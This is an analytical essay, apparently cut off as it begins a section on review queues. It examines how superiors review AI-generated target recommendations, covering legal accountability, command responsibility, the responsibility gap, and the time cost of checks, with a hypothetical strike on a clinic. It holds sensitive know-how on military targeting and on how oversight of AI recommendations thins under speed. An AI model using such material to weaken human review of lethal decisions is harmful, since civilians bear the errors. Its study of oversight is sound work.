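# Command review of machine-assisted military decisions: accountability and speed

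## How a machine-assisted strike decision passes up the chain of command

Before an armed force attacks a building or a vehicle, several people usually take part in the decision. An analyst proposes the target, specialists examine it, and an officer of sufficient rank approves or rejects the strike. In some forces, software now does much of the early work. It sorts images, radio intercepts and other data and proposes targets faster than a staff could find them by hand. The proposals then go up a chain of command that armies designed for a slower flow of targets. Lawyers, officers and researchers disagree about how useful review by superiors still is and how much of the saved time it uses up.

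In a simple case, a system proposes a building as an arms store, an analyst accepts the proposal, and a general gives the signature required before an aircraft may attack. The dispute is about what that signature adds. It might add a fresh look at the evidence or a judgement about the wider campaign that no analyst could make, or it might be only a formality.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides. Armed forces have had such systems since the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). The early ones used decision trees that experts wrote by hand, while current ones learn patterns from large bodies of data. The approval authority is the officer whose consent a given kind of strike requires. In a layered review, more than one person or office, usually of rising rank, checks a decision before,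 during or after the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). That may well be so, but it leaves open what the person making the final decision has actually checked.

### One building, from sensor to damage report

The American manual on joint targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the process into six phases. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes the NATO version, also with six phases, based on documents, training courses and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. In both, a commander sets objectives and guidance; staff develop and rank targets; planners match weapons to them; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out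 the attack; and analysts assess the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relies on internal documents that Bloomberg saw, reports that the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine in April 2026, giving AI a larger role in designating targets.

In a hypothetical case, a two-storey concrete building stands beside a road junction on the edge of an enemy-held town. A four-year-old database entry lists it as a cold store.

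Drones film the junction, satellites photograph it, and a listening post records the phones nearby. No person watches all of this. More than 179 data feeds go into the Maven Smart System, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). With this US platform, 20 people once matched the targeting work of 2,000.

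Computer-vision models pick out vehicles, structures and changes in the terrain from the feeds, and language models search text for people, places and signs of intent, as Wood and colleagues describe. In the invented case, the models count trucks that arrive after dark, match their outlines to army types and link one phone to a supply officer. The screen shows only the label "probable munitions store", a score of 0.87 and a place on a ranked list. The score reflects how closely the pattern resembles the model's training examples. It doesn't show who else uses the building. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that such outputs lack the context people usually need to understand changing patterns of behaviour. Bode also distinguishes between using these systems to describe (these trucks came), to predict (more will come on Thursday) and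 to recommend (strike before then), and a reviewer has to know which of these is on the screen.

The analyst sees the label before the evidence, and can then replay the video, look for guards or loading gear, and ask for another drone pass. The analyst may rely on the machine's output more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject it more than its accuracy warrants (algorithm aversion). Both definitions depend on the system's accuracy, so nobody can diagnose either fault from a single acceptance or refusal.

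If the analyst is satisfied, they put the case into an electronic target folder, which will hold the intelligence, planning and legal material on the building. Everyone further up the chain works from this folder. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of all targeting, so most of what the general will later approve is already settled at this level.

Staffs then do a wider check, called vetting, of whether the intelligence is right and whether the building serves the enemy as described in the folder. Ekelhof thinks it important to vet every target, since a gap could lead to mistaken attacks and breaches of the laws of war, but under the American manual vetting is optional. The commander requests it from the intelligence agencies for targets with a high risk of misidentification or a possible dual use, because vetting everything would strain the agencies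 and take attention from the risky cases. Their answer does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say its purpose is to make the uncertainty plain, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". Reserving scarce experts for risky cases is reasonable, but it means the cold store gets this extra check only if somebody already suspects that the label might be wrong. In a 2016 manual on target development, which Aftergood (2016) made public, the Pentagon warned in bold type that poor diligence can, in extreme cases, do strategic harm to the United States and its allies.

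In the next step, validation, a board compares the target with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own limits on when it may use its weapons. Staff also compare the address with the no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. A legal adviser reads the folder and in effect advises whether the force may attack the target, assuming it is a munitions store.

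Now suppose an aid group opened a clinic on the ground floor last year and nobody updated the database. The check against the no-strike list finds no match, and the lawyer gives advice that would be correct if the facts in the folder were true. The lawyer can catch this mistake only by looking beyond the folder and asking how old the database entry is.

Planners then choose a weapon, and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians. The staff work from the size and construction of the building, the distance to its neighbours, the known effects of the bomb and an assumption about how many people are inside at a given hour. For a cold store at night, they assume that almost no one is inside. Ekelhof stresses that the result is an estimate, not a certainty, and the American manual bars commanders from basing their decision on that estimate alone.

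The estimate of expected civilian harm also helps determine who can approve a strike. If it exceeds the criteria for the theatre of war, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. US commanders have also worked under explicit cut-offs for expected civilian casualties, which limited the strikes that an officer in the field could approve. In Defense Daily, Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended such figures, arguing that they force a conversation about what is acceptable. But under these rules, the reviewer's rank depends on the quality of the estimate. If the people making the estimate do not know about a clinic, the estimate stays low, and a more junior officer decides a case that would otherwise have gone to a higher office or been stopped.

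Targeting staff condense each target folder into a brief for the approval authority. The commander hears it at a coordination board alongside legal and political advisers and representatives of the land, sea, air and special forces, and can approve the target, refuse it or suspend it for lack of intelligence. A machine may also have helped to order the list of targets. A US defence official has described a possible arrangement in which a generative AI system ranks targets and recommends which to strike first, with people vetting the result, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026).

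The commander knows things the analyst does not, such as what the campaign needs this week, which other operation a strike might disrupt, and how an ally would react. The commander's approval adds a judgement on those matters, but it adds to the assessment of whether the building holds munitions only if the commander asks for evidence that the brief left out.

The aircrew receive coordinates, a weapon and a label for the target. They are the first in the chain to see the building as it is at the time of the attack. The American manual requires identification of the target before the attack and continued attention to changes during it, so the crew can still call it off. A queue of patients at the door would be a reason to do so, but at three in the morning the patients are indoors and there is no queue for the crew to see.

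Afterwards, analysts study the video to see whether the bomb hit and what it destroyed. Harm to civilians is harder to establish. Ekelhof notes that it may not be visible from the air and that somebody may have to inspect the site on the ground, which is seldom possible in a town under enemy control. The commander uses the result in further planning. In the invented case, the strike is recorded as a successful hit on a munitions store, and if developers later train the software on past strikes, it will be included as a correct example.

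The analyst, lawyer, estimator, commander, crew and assessor have now all handled the case, and the same outdated entry shaped what each of them looked for. An independent check is a review whose errors do not come from the same data, software or assumptions as the decision under review. By that standard, the lawyer is independent of the analyst on the law but not on what the building is. A daylight drone pass or a call to the aid agencies working in the town would have been an independent check on what the building is, and neither requires a senior officer.

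### Consent, veto and the time available

The cold store was a deliberate target, which staff choose and check in advance, usually over days or longer. A rocket launcher that drives out of a barn is a dynamic target, which appears during operations and requires a decision in minutes or hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of diligence in both cases but accept less detail about a dynamic target. They also say that a single aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may go from detection to attack with a much shorter approval process. An "on-call" target has features of both categories, because staff plan the attack in advance and the crew carries it out when the launcher appears.

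Which category dominates depends partly on preparation. Studying an enemy's air defences or fuel supply can take many months, and starting in peacetime is politically delicate for alliances. Ekelhof warns that a force may therefore run out of prepared targets in the first days or weeks of a war and then mostly react to events.

So far a person has taken every decision to attack. By contrast, under a Pentagon definition that Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* reproduces, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they do not need the operator's approval. Sari (2026) observes that armed forces have up to now used such weapons mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Wood and colleagues insist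 on distinguishing autonomous weapons from systems that make recommendations, because an objection to one need not apply to the other. An error in a recommendation has to get past people before it kills anyone, whereas people make their decisions about an autonomous weapon earlier, when they choose where, when and against what to activate it.

A system's hardware does not always determine which kind it is. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator who supervises and may step in. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Altius as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users operate with less autonomy than it is capable of.

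The Altius can be run so that it strikes only if the operator consents, or so that it strikes unless the operator vetoes. The first arrangement is usually called having a human "in the loop" and the second having a human "on the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites the standard definition of an "on the loop" weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force under an operator who can override it. An override is any human decision that goes against the machine's recommendation or stops its action. Bode adds that the veto may have a time limit. If the operator is distracted, unsure or waiting for a better picture when the time runs out, the strike goes ahead just as if the operator had agreed. Under a consent rule, the same hesitation delays the strike and may lose the target, which is serious when the target is a missile on its way to a ship.

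How long people have also decides at which moments they can review anything.

| Time available | Before the strike | During the strike | After the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Analysts, lawyers and a board examine this target; the case can go to higher headquarters | The commander or the crew can call it off | Inquiry possible |
| Minutes | One officer checks this target against guidance from above, with legal advice if a lawyer is on hand | The crew can call it off while it still sees the target | Inquiry possible |
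| Seconds | Commanders can only set limits: which threats, what area, what hours | An operator can at most veto | Inquiry possible |

When there are only seconds to respond, superiors can review the general rule beforehand but not the individual case. Some aircraft release decoys automatically when they detect jamming, and Ekelhof reports that the crew's only part is to flick a "consent" switch at the start of the mission. Ships' guns and ground batteries that shoot down missiles can work in a similar way. Ekelhof distinguishes this kind of self-defence from targeting proper because no elaborate process precedes it.

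Commanders use a milder form of the same method when they have minutes to decide. For urgent targets, the American manual advises them to do as much of the coordination and deciding as possible in advance, and to give authority to whichever control post has the best information. This saves time, but the situation may no longer match what the commander had in mind. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the approval still covers a search for single tanks in the area, and whether the commander is responsible if the swarm then breaks the law.

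However quickly a strike decision was made, an inquiry can examine it afterwards if somebody kept the records. The inquiry cannot help the people the strike hit, so its value depends on what it changes about later strikes and whom it can hold to account.

### Three things people call accountability

Accountability is a named person's duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. In arguments about military software, people also use the word in narrower and broader senses, and a superior's signature satisfies some of these better than others.

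Legal liability is the narrowest kind of accountability. A court may punish a person, or a state may owe compensation. Under command responsibility, one form of legal liability, a superior is criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. The signature approving the cold store strike is useful here because it records who consented and when, though a court would still want to know what that officer knew.

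The duty to explain a strike is owed to a senior commander, a parliament or the families of the dead, even where nobody broke the law. It requires more of the officer who signed than legal responsibility does. A general who heard a short brief can explain why the strike suited the campaign, but not why the software gave the building a score of 0.87 or why nobody asked about the ground floor. The general can only pass those questions down to people whose names may not be recorded anywhere.

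Institutional learning means that the force finds out what went wrong and corrects it. To do this, it needs records of which database entry was used, how old the entry was, and what the analyst had on screen and for how long, more than it needs the names of the people involved. It may find that everyone followed a faulty procedure.

An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft calls for a measure to serve each purpose: disclosure of the algorithms to those who review a strike, independent investigations with binding access, modeled on those in civil aviation, and treaty-based liability for civilian harm that AI causes. Each measure is defensible, but they can conflict. An officer who expects a trial has good reason to say little to an investigator, even one who only wants to know why the entry was four years out of date.

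## What the law and moral theory ask of a superior who approves

The general who signs for the strike on the cold store could face trial on two separate grounds. Signing is a way of taking part in the attack, so a court would ask what the general knew and intended when signing. The general also commands the people who prepared the attack, so a court could ask whether the general failed to prevent or punish a crime they committed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes the two grounds in *Command responsibility and failure to act*, and only the second is command responsibility in the legal sense. People also use the phrase loosely for everything a commander is answerable for, which makes the legal doctrine seem better suited to machine errors than it is.

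### Taking part in the attack

Suppose the bomb kills patients in the clinic on the ground floor. The *Rome Statute*, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, normally holds people criminally responsible only if they acted with intent and knowledge. A mistake of fact rules out responsibility if it means the required intent or knowledge was missing. A general who honestly believes that the building holds munitions does not intend to attack civilians. Under this rule, it makes no difference whether the belief came from a careful staff or from a score of 0.87, or whether a more curious officer would have asked about the ground floor.

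A general who has doubts and signs anyway is a harder case. In *War Torts*, which discusses autonomous weapons, Rebecca Crootof concludes that nobody is directly liable if no one intended the violation or acted recklessly. This leaves room to convict an officer who knowingly ran an unjustified risk. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, reads the relevant war crimes as requiring direct intent, though she expects the test to shift towards knowledge and risk. On either view, a general who never hears the doubts is legally safer than one who does, which undermines review by giving generals a reason to avoid hearing them.

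The legal test for knowledge is harder to apply when a superior approves many strikes. Suppose a general approves 400 strikes in a month and audits show that 5 percent of the system's labels are wrong. If nobody catches the errors, about 20 strikes will hit the wrong target. Under the Rome Statute, a person has knowledge of a consequence if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The general seems to meet that definition for the month as a whole, but not for any single strike, because each one is probably sound. Criminal charges usually concern particular attacks, so a court would probably apply the test to each strike separately. No court has had to decide the question. Bo, writing in 2025, knew of no war crimes prosecution over an AI-enabled targeting system.

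A superior's signature also affects the liability of subordinates. Under the Statute, an order excuses a subordinate only if the subordinate had a legal duty to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to bomb a munitions store does not look unlawful to an aircrew. If a court found the attack criminal, the crew could cite the order in their defence, and the general could claim to have made an honest mistake.

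### Command responsibility and a machine's error

*Article 86* (1977) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the second ground. A subordinate's breach does not free superiors from responsibility if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it. Article 87, in the ICRC's summary, requires commanders to prevent grave breaches by their subordinates and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies a different knowledge test to military commanders, who are liable if they "should have known", and lawyers still argue over how far this differs from the test in Article 86.

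Spadaro (2023) explains in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that all versions of the doctrine require a superior and a subordinate, knowledge or grounds for knowledge, and a failure to act. Criminal liability also requires that a subordinate whom a court could punish has committed every element of a crime. A machine error usually does not meet this last requirement. If the analyst honestly believed the label, the analyst committed no war crime, so the general could not be liable as a supervisor.

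Some lawyers have tried to get around this by treating an autonomous weapon as the subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that a commander can direct the weapon, limit it to an area or a period, and withdraw it, much as with soldiers. Spadaro replies that commanders do all this with every weapon, including missiles, which nobody considers subordinates. Commanders train soldiers on the assumption that they have common sense and a basic morality, and can threaten them with punishment. Neither such training nor the threat of punishment works on a machine. Spadaro's reply seems right, and it applies even more strongly to decision-support software, which only makes recommendations.

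The Protocol may cover slightly more conduct than the criminal statutes, because Article 86 refers to a "breach" of the Protocol and to "penal or disciplinary responsibility". A planner who carelessly skips a required check may breach the Protocol without committing a war crime. On that reading, a superior who knew that planners were skipping checks and let them continue could be disciplined, even though no one could face trial.

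The superior-subordinate relationship can also be missing. The test is effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or repress crimes or to refer them to the authorities. Courts look for powers to give orders, discipline people and open investigations. An officer may have the authority to approve a strike but none of these powers over the people who prepared the case for it. In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, described an Australian commander who acts on a recommendation from an ally's model, backed by sixteen hours of work by allied intelligence staff whom the commander has never met. The commander takes part in the strike by authorising it but does not command the people who may have made the mistake.

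Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that the "should have known" test presumes foresight commanders often lack, because they do not have the expertise to predict how an autonomous system will behave in combat. That may be true of a system's first unexpected failure. But after the third strike on a building with an outdated database entry, a commander who receives damage reports can see the pattern without understanding machine learning. Even then, the doctrine covers only what a superior knew or should have known about subordinates' crimes, and repeated honest errors do not amount to crimes.

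The International Criminal Court's appeal judgment in *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) is the best guide to what a superior must do, although the case did not involve software. Bemba commanded a Congolese force whose soldiers murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. A trial chamber convicted him in 2016, but the appeals chamber reversed the conviction by three votes to two. The majority held that commanders need not use every conceivable measure. They may weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks, including its effect on current operations, and choose the least disruptive one that can reasonably be expected to prevent or repress the crimes. The majority also held that judges must say concretely what the commander should have done and must not reason from hindsight.

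This ruling lets a commander preserve some speed. If planners knowingly pass off old records as new, a general need not personally review every folder. It might be enough to require a new check of any record older than six months before a strike relies on it, which would delay only some of the strikes. But the general could not simply wait and punish people later. In tribunal rulings that the Case Matrix Network has collected, judges held that a superior who knew of a coming crime and did not prevent it "cannot make up for his failure" by punishing the offenders.

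### What counts as a feasible check

Article 57 of the Protocol binds the general directly, regardless of what any subordinate did, because it applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", of any rank. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive. This duty is much more useful than command responsibility for mistakes like the one about the clinic, because it concerns the quality of the check and does not depend on anyone's criminal intent.

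*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) treats verification as a duty of effort, not of result. A force need not buy advanced sensors, but it must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it. If it is in doubt, it must get more information, and an attack on mere suspicion is unlawful. If time has passed between planning and attack, someone must check that nothing has changed. In the cold store case, the drone was available and the database entry was four years old.

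States have argued over the word "feasible" since they negotiated the Protocol. When Britain signed, it took the word to mean what was practicable in all the circumstances, including those relevant to the success of military operations. Critics feared that this would let armies put military interests first, and when Britain ratified the Protocol, it added humanitarian considerations to its wording. So an army may take lost time into account, but it has to weigh the delay against the risk to civilians.

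How much a delay matters depends on what would be lost by waiting. A munitions store will still be there after a daylight drone pass, but a rocket launcher may be gone. For targets that may disappear, Quéguiner accepts a faster analysis based on criteria set in advance, as long as it leaves room for practical precautions, though that room can be very small. According to Human Rights Watch, the assessment of civilian harm during the 2003 invasion of Iraq worked fairly well for targets planned in advance but not for those that emerged suddenly.

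A case from the Kosovo war shows how pausing an attack can protect civilians. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces seldom moved in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower, more stable aircraft to look. When it reported a mix of military and civilian vehicles, they called off the attacks. Quéguiner, who describes the case, approves of the pause but adds that the planners might still be liable because they should have had these doubts before the first wave.

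Fast software creates a difficulty that the drafters of 1977 did not face. Suppose a system proposes 200 targets a day and the staff can properly check 40. They lack time to check the other 160 only because the force wants to strike all 200, and in most cases it could strike fewer. If the commander could still call those checks infeasible, an army could loosen its own obligations by buying faster software. Under the British wording, a commander could argue that success depends on a high tempo, and in the first hours of a war that may sometimes be true. But success would have to depend on striking the particular targets quickly, which is not obviously the case for a cold store at a road junction.

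Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the idea of one fixed level of certainty that makes a target "certain enough", so no score, whether 0.87 or 0.94, can discharge the duty to verify. In The Cove's scenario, the score is 0.94, the commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds to advise. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet specify what standard the commander must meet in that time.

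A breach of Article 57 is not automatically a crime. Quéguiner distinguishes an honest mistake made after all feasible precautions from a negligent act, and says that negligence gives rise to state responsibility, as distinct from individual responsibility. The state may therefore owe redress for a careless strike even if none of the officers involved has committed a crime.

### The responsibility gap

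The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a similar problem in a 2004 article that named the "responsibility gap". He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning in use can do neither well enough, so no one can fairly be blamed for some of the harms it will cause.

Robert Sparrow applied the point to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and that no one can fairly be held responsible when a weapon chooses its own targets. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, the officer who sent it did not choose the target, and the machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

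The argument is strongest for a weapon that selects its own targets. With decision-support software, an officer chooses the target, so there is always someone who could be blamed. It is less clear whether that person had enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame, and a ninety-second window allows little of either.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that war has always had such gaps. A soldier who fires on a car, sincerely believing it is an enemy tank, commits no crime, and neither does the operator of a normally reliable missile that goes astray. On this view, autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen the gap, and Heller expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do. The comparison is fair in principle, but as Bo objects, statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so nobody can say which gap is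 wider. The fact that a gap has long existed also doesn't show that armies must accept it.

Schieman denies that responsibility disappears, and argues that people will share it much as they always have, but with greater duties of foresight and competence. This answers Matthias quite well, because an officer who cannot predict how a system will behave in a town it was never tested on can still decide not to use it there, and can answer for that decision.

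Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, goes further and argues that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. Filler's model of accountability is the captain of a US Navy ship, who loses her command after a negligent collision even though she was asleep in her cabin. She committed no crime and did not steer the ship, but the navy removes captains who fail to build crews that can act responsibly without constant supervision. Filler also warns against confusing a good audit trail with accountability, since a log records how a recommendation arose, but somebody still has to answer for acting on it.

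The reply that the accountability gap is a choice is the strongest, partly because it does not depend on criminal law. A navy can hold a captain accountable even when the captain was asleep, because it decided long ago to do so. An army could close the gap by treating generals the same way when their headquarters keeps bombing from old records. It could also choose not to, and the reply gives little reason to expect that it will act. Filler sees a tendency for senior leaders to plead ignorance, which concentrates accountability on the people below them.

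### Spreading accountability along the chain

Bo wants accountability to cover the whole socio-technical system, meaning the people, the software and the procedures together, and would stop asking whether the human or the machine made the error. Programmers set the parameters, workers label the training data, analysts accept or reject the results, and the software shapes what analysts and commanders consider. Errors along this chain cause one another. Bo cites the idea of a "forced error", a mistake that a person makes but that earlier features of the system made inevitable. An analyst who gets four minutes and an outdated record is close to that position.

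In criminal law this would mean rethinking who carries out an attack, what state of mind makes them guilty and what counts as causing the harm. Bo expects more cases about omissions, such as failing to supervise, and more attention to which risks a person could foresee. Programmers, and the officials who review new weapons for legality, might also be held liable. Bo presents these as predictions and open questions. The argument is convincing as a diagnosis but less so as a basis for trials, because the further a person stands from the strike, the harder it is to show that they foresaw it. Bo also concedes that causation may be impossible to test with some opaque systems. The approach looks more promising for inquiries and discipline, which can examine a procedure without first finding a guilty mind.

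If nobody deliberately distributes accountability, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the event. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. In the aviation cases that Bo cites from Elish's work, automated systems took over more and more of the flying while responsibility stayed with the pilot.

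In a targeting chain, the person in that position could be the analyst who clicked "accept" or the general who signed the approval after having two minutes to read the brief. An army that adds a senior signature mainly to make someone answerable may be creating a crumple zone at a higher rank. The signature gives families and parliaments someone to hold responsible, but it does not give anyone a better chance of preventing the deaths.

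Peter Margulies tries to match a commander's responsibility to what the commander can control. In a 2017 chapter on autonomous weapons, he proposed a standard of "dynamic diligence", under which commanders with specialist knowledge would keep assessing what the system does, adjust the limits on where, when and how long it operates, and maintain an interface that lets people intervene. Much of this work happens between strikes, so it need not slow individual strikes. The standard also fits Quéguiner's view that a force must change its precautions when they repeatedly fail to protect civilians.

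Spadaro lists Margulies among those who would adapt command responsibility to machines, but the lack of an underlying crime is also an obstacle here. A commander who neglects to monitor a system has not failed to prevent a subordinate's war crime if no subordinate committed one. The standard would need a new offence, or it could start as a military duty with dismissal as the penalty. The military duty seems more realistic because an army can adopt it without waiting for a treaty.

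### Three officers and one clinic

The political theorist Dennis Thompson coined the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Suppose a captain, a major and a general handle the cold store.

The captain has reviewed 60 proposed munitions stores this month, and later evidence bore out 57 of them. On the night video, the captain sees covered trucks arriving, as the software reported, and marks the building "confirmed". The major, who knows that the captain is careful, checks the no-strike list, finds no match, reviews the estimate of civilian harm and signs. The general has twelve folders that evening. This one has two signatures from good officers, so the general asks how the strike would help Thursday's river crossing, gets a sensible answer and approves the strike.

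Each of them relied on a colleague with a good record. The captain assumed that the major would find out who else used the building, while the major thought "confirmed" meant that someone had already done so. The general assumed that both signers had checked, so no one asked about the ground floor.

None of the three intended to attack civilians, so none is guilty as a participant. Without a crime by the captain or the major, the general is not liable for failing to prevent one. The attack may still have breached Article 57, since the entry was old, a drone was available in the morning and the store would have stayed where it was, but that is a claim against the state. Hathaway and Khan, whom Bo quotes, write that in such a chain the commander blames flawed intelligence, the targeting staff blame pressure from the commander, and "everyone can persuade themselves" that the fault lay elsewhere.

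Without the major and the general, the captain would have made the same honest mistake, and it still would not have been a crime. The extra signatures did change who has to explain it. If an investigator asks why nobody checked the ground floor, each of the three officers can say that it looked like a colleague's job, whereas a captain acting alone would have to answer for it.

Each officer can be fully responsible, rather than bearing a third of the responsibility. Two guards who both sleep through their watch are each fully to blame, and Quéguiner holds that a chain of decisions has "as many levels of liability as there are links". The intelligence staff answer for unreliable information, and those who decide answer for choosing badly despite good information. It is also unsafe to assign all the responsibility to the top. A Nuremberg judgment in the Mazal Library's collection warned that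 if unit commanders were not responsible and responsibility passed up from grade to grade, only one person could ever be held to account.

Suppose that a week earlier the general had read a damage report on two strikes that went wrong because of outdated entries, and that the captain and the major never saw it. The general can no longer reasonably rely on them. Asking how old the entry was would have taken less than a minute, and the general had the power to hold the strike until morning. The third signature now adds a responsible person, because the general knew something the others did not and could have acted on it. A criminal conviction would still be unlikely, but an army that treated generals as the navy treats captains would have good grounds to remove this one.

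The general could also have used the report to assign the missing check to someone. A standing order, for example, might require the major to record who uses each building and when this was last checked. If the major then signed without checking, an investigator would know whom to question, and the captain could no longer be blamed for leaving the check to the major. If the general learned that majors were routinely signing without checking and did nothing, the general would also have failed in a duty, and the damage reports and signed forms would show when that failure occurred.

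## How much time review costs and how many errors it can catch

If a standing order required the major to record who uses each building, each folder would take a few minutes longer to review. That hardly matters for one folder, but at several hundred a day, the army could lose much of the time it bought the software to save. How much it loses depends on how fast the folders arrive and how many people share the work.

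### What the speed figures measure

The comparison of about 20 people using Maven with more than 2,000 working without it comes from exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps's small targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that many regard as the most efficient in US military history. Army leaders now hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to strike it. Probasco deliberately left out operational details, so the comparison provides little evidence of how many mistakes either cell made. The exercises also ended with live fire at practice targets, which don't contain civilian facilities such as clinics.

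The figure is about staff, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) restates it as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately. That is a different claim, because twenty people could do the work of 2,000 without any single target moving faster through the chain. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has cited a classified study in which the system let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*. A former NATO general told the magazine that work which took dozens of people tens of hours could be cut to two minutes. These estimates may well be right, but they measure different things, and most come from people who built or ran the system.

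Much of the time saved seems to come from gathering information faster, which leaves time for careful review. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time getting data and 3 percent analysing it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. By that ratio, a ten-hour case would have involved 9 hours 42 minutes of collection and 18 minutes of analysis. If software cut the collection to 12 minutes, the case would take half an hour with no less analysis than before. The army could then double the analysis to 36 minutes and still finish about twelve times faster than before.

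Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, and armies do not have to use the time saved that way. The reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also said that the ability to cross-check is declining as the process speeds up.

### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a briefing that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average (Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). According to Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), the two countries declared hitting more targets in 100 hours than the coalition against Islamic State did in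 its first six months.

The 86 seconds are the average gap between one target and the next, not the time somebody had to consider each target. Caine spoke of months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets, and CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* explains that US forces worked from a long-standing list on the first day. Ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* describes how Israel had also built a "target bank" well before the war.

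Some targets were probably new. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that many would have been on the move and might not have been on any list. Maven "suggested hundreds of targets", according to Washington Post sources cited in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. None of these accounts gives the proportion of old targets to new ones, so they can't show how long a typical review lasted.

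After the tenth day, the pace fell to 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS thinks one reason was that US forces were running out of targets on the original list. Staff had to identify each new target, validate it and plan the attack. Over the first 38 days, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*), an average of about one every four minutes.

On the first day, throughput (the number of targets a chain can process in a given time) was high, but latency (the time from detecting a target to acting on it) was often very long. The two can vary separately. Planners of daily air sorties have worked to a 72-hour timeline for decades, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If each day's plan takes three days to prepare and covers 1,000 targets, staff are working on 3,000 targets at any time and finish 1,000 a day. An extra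 hour's check on each target need not delay any aircraft if it happens while other staff are arranging the refuelling.

Rechecking 1,000 targets at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours of work, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. The United States spent the 30 days before the war moving forces into the region, so a recheck of that size would have fitted into the preparations.

When a review takes place matters more here than how many hours it takes. A long delay before a strike gives staff more time to check a building, but the building's use may change in that time. A building that has been on a list for three years may have been reviewed thoroughly, but only for how it was used three years ago. The Economist suggests that a failure to recheck an old target may explain the strike on a girls' school in Minab.

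### A queue at the reviewer's desk

Reviewers cannot check in advance a dynamic target, such as a rocket launcher leaving a barn. A simple queue model is useful here, though all its numbers are illustrative.

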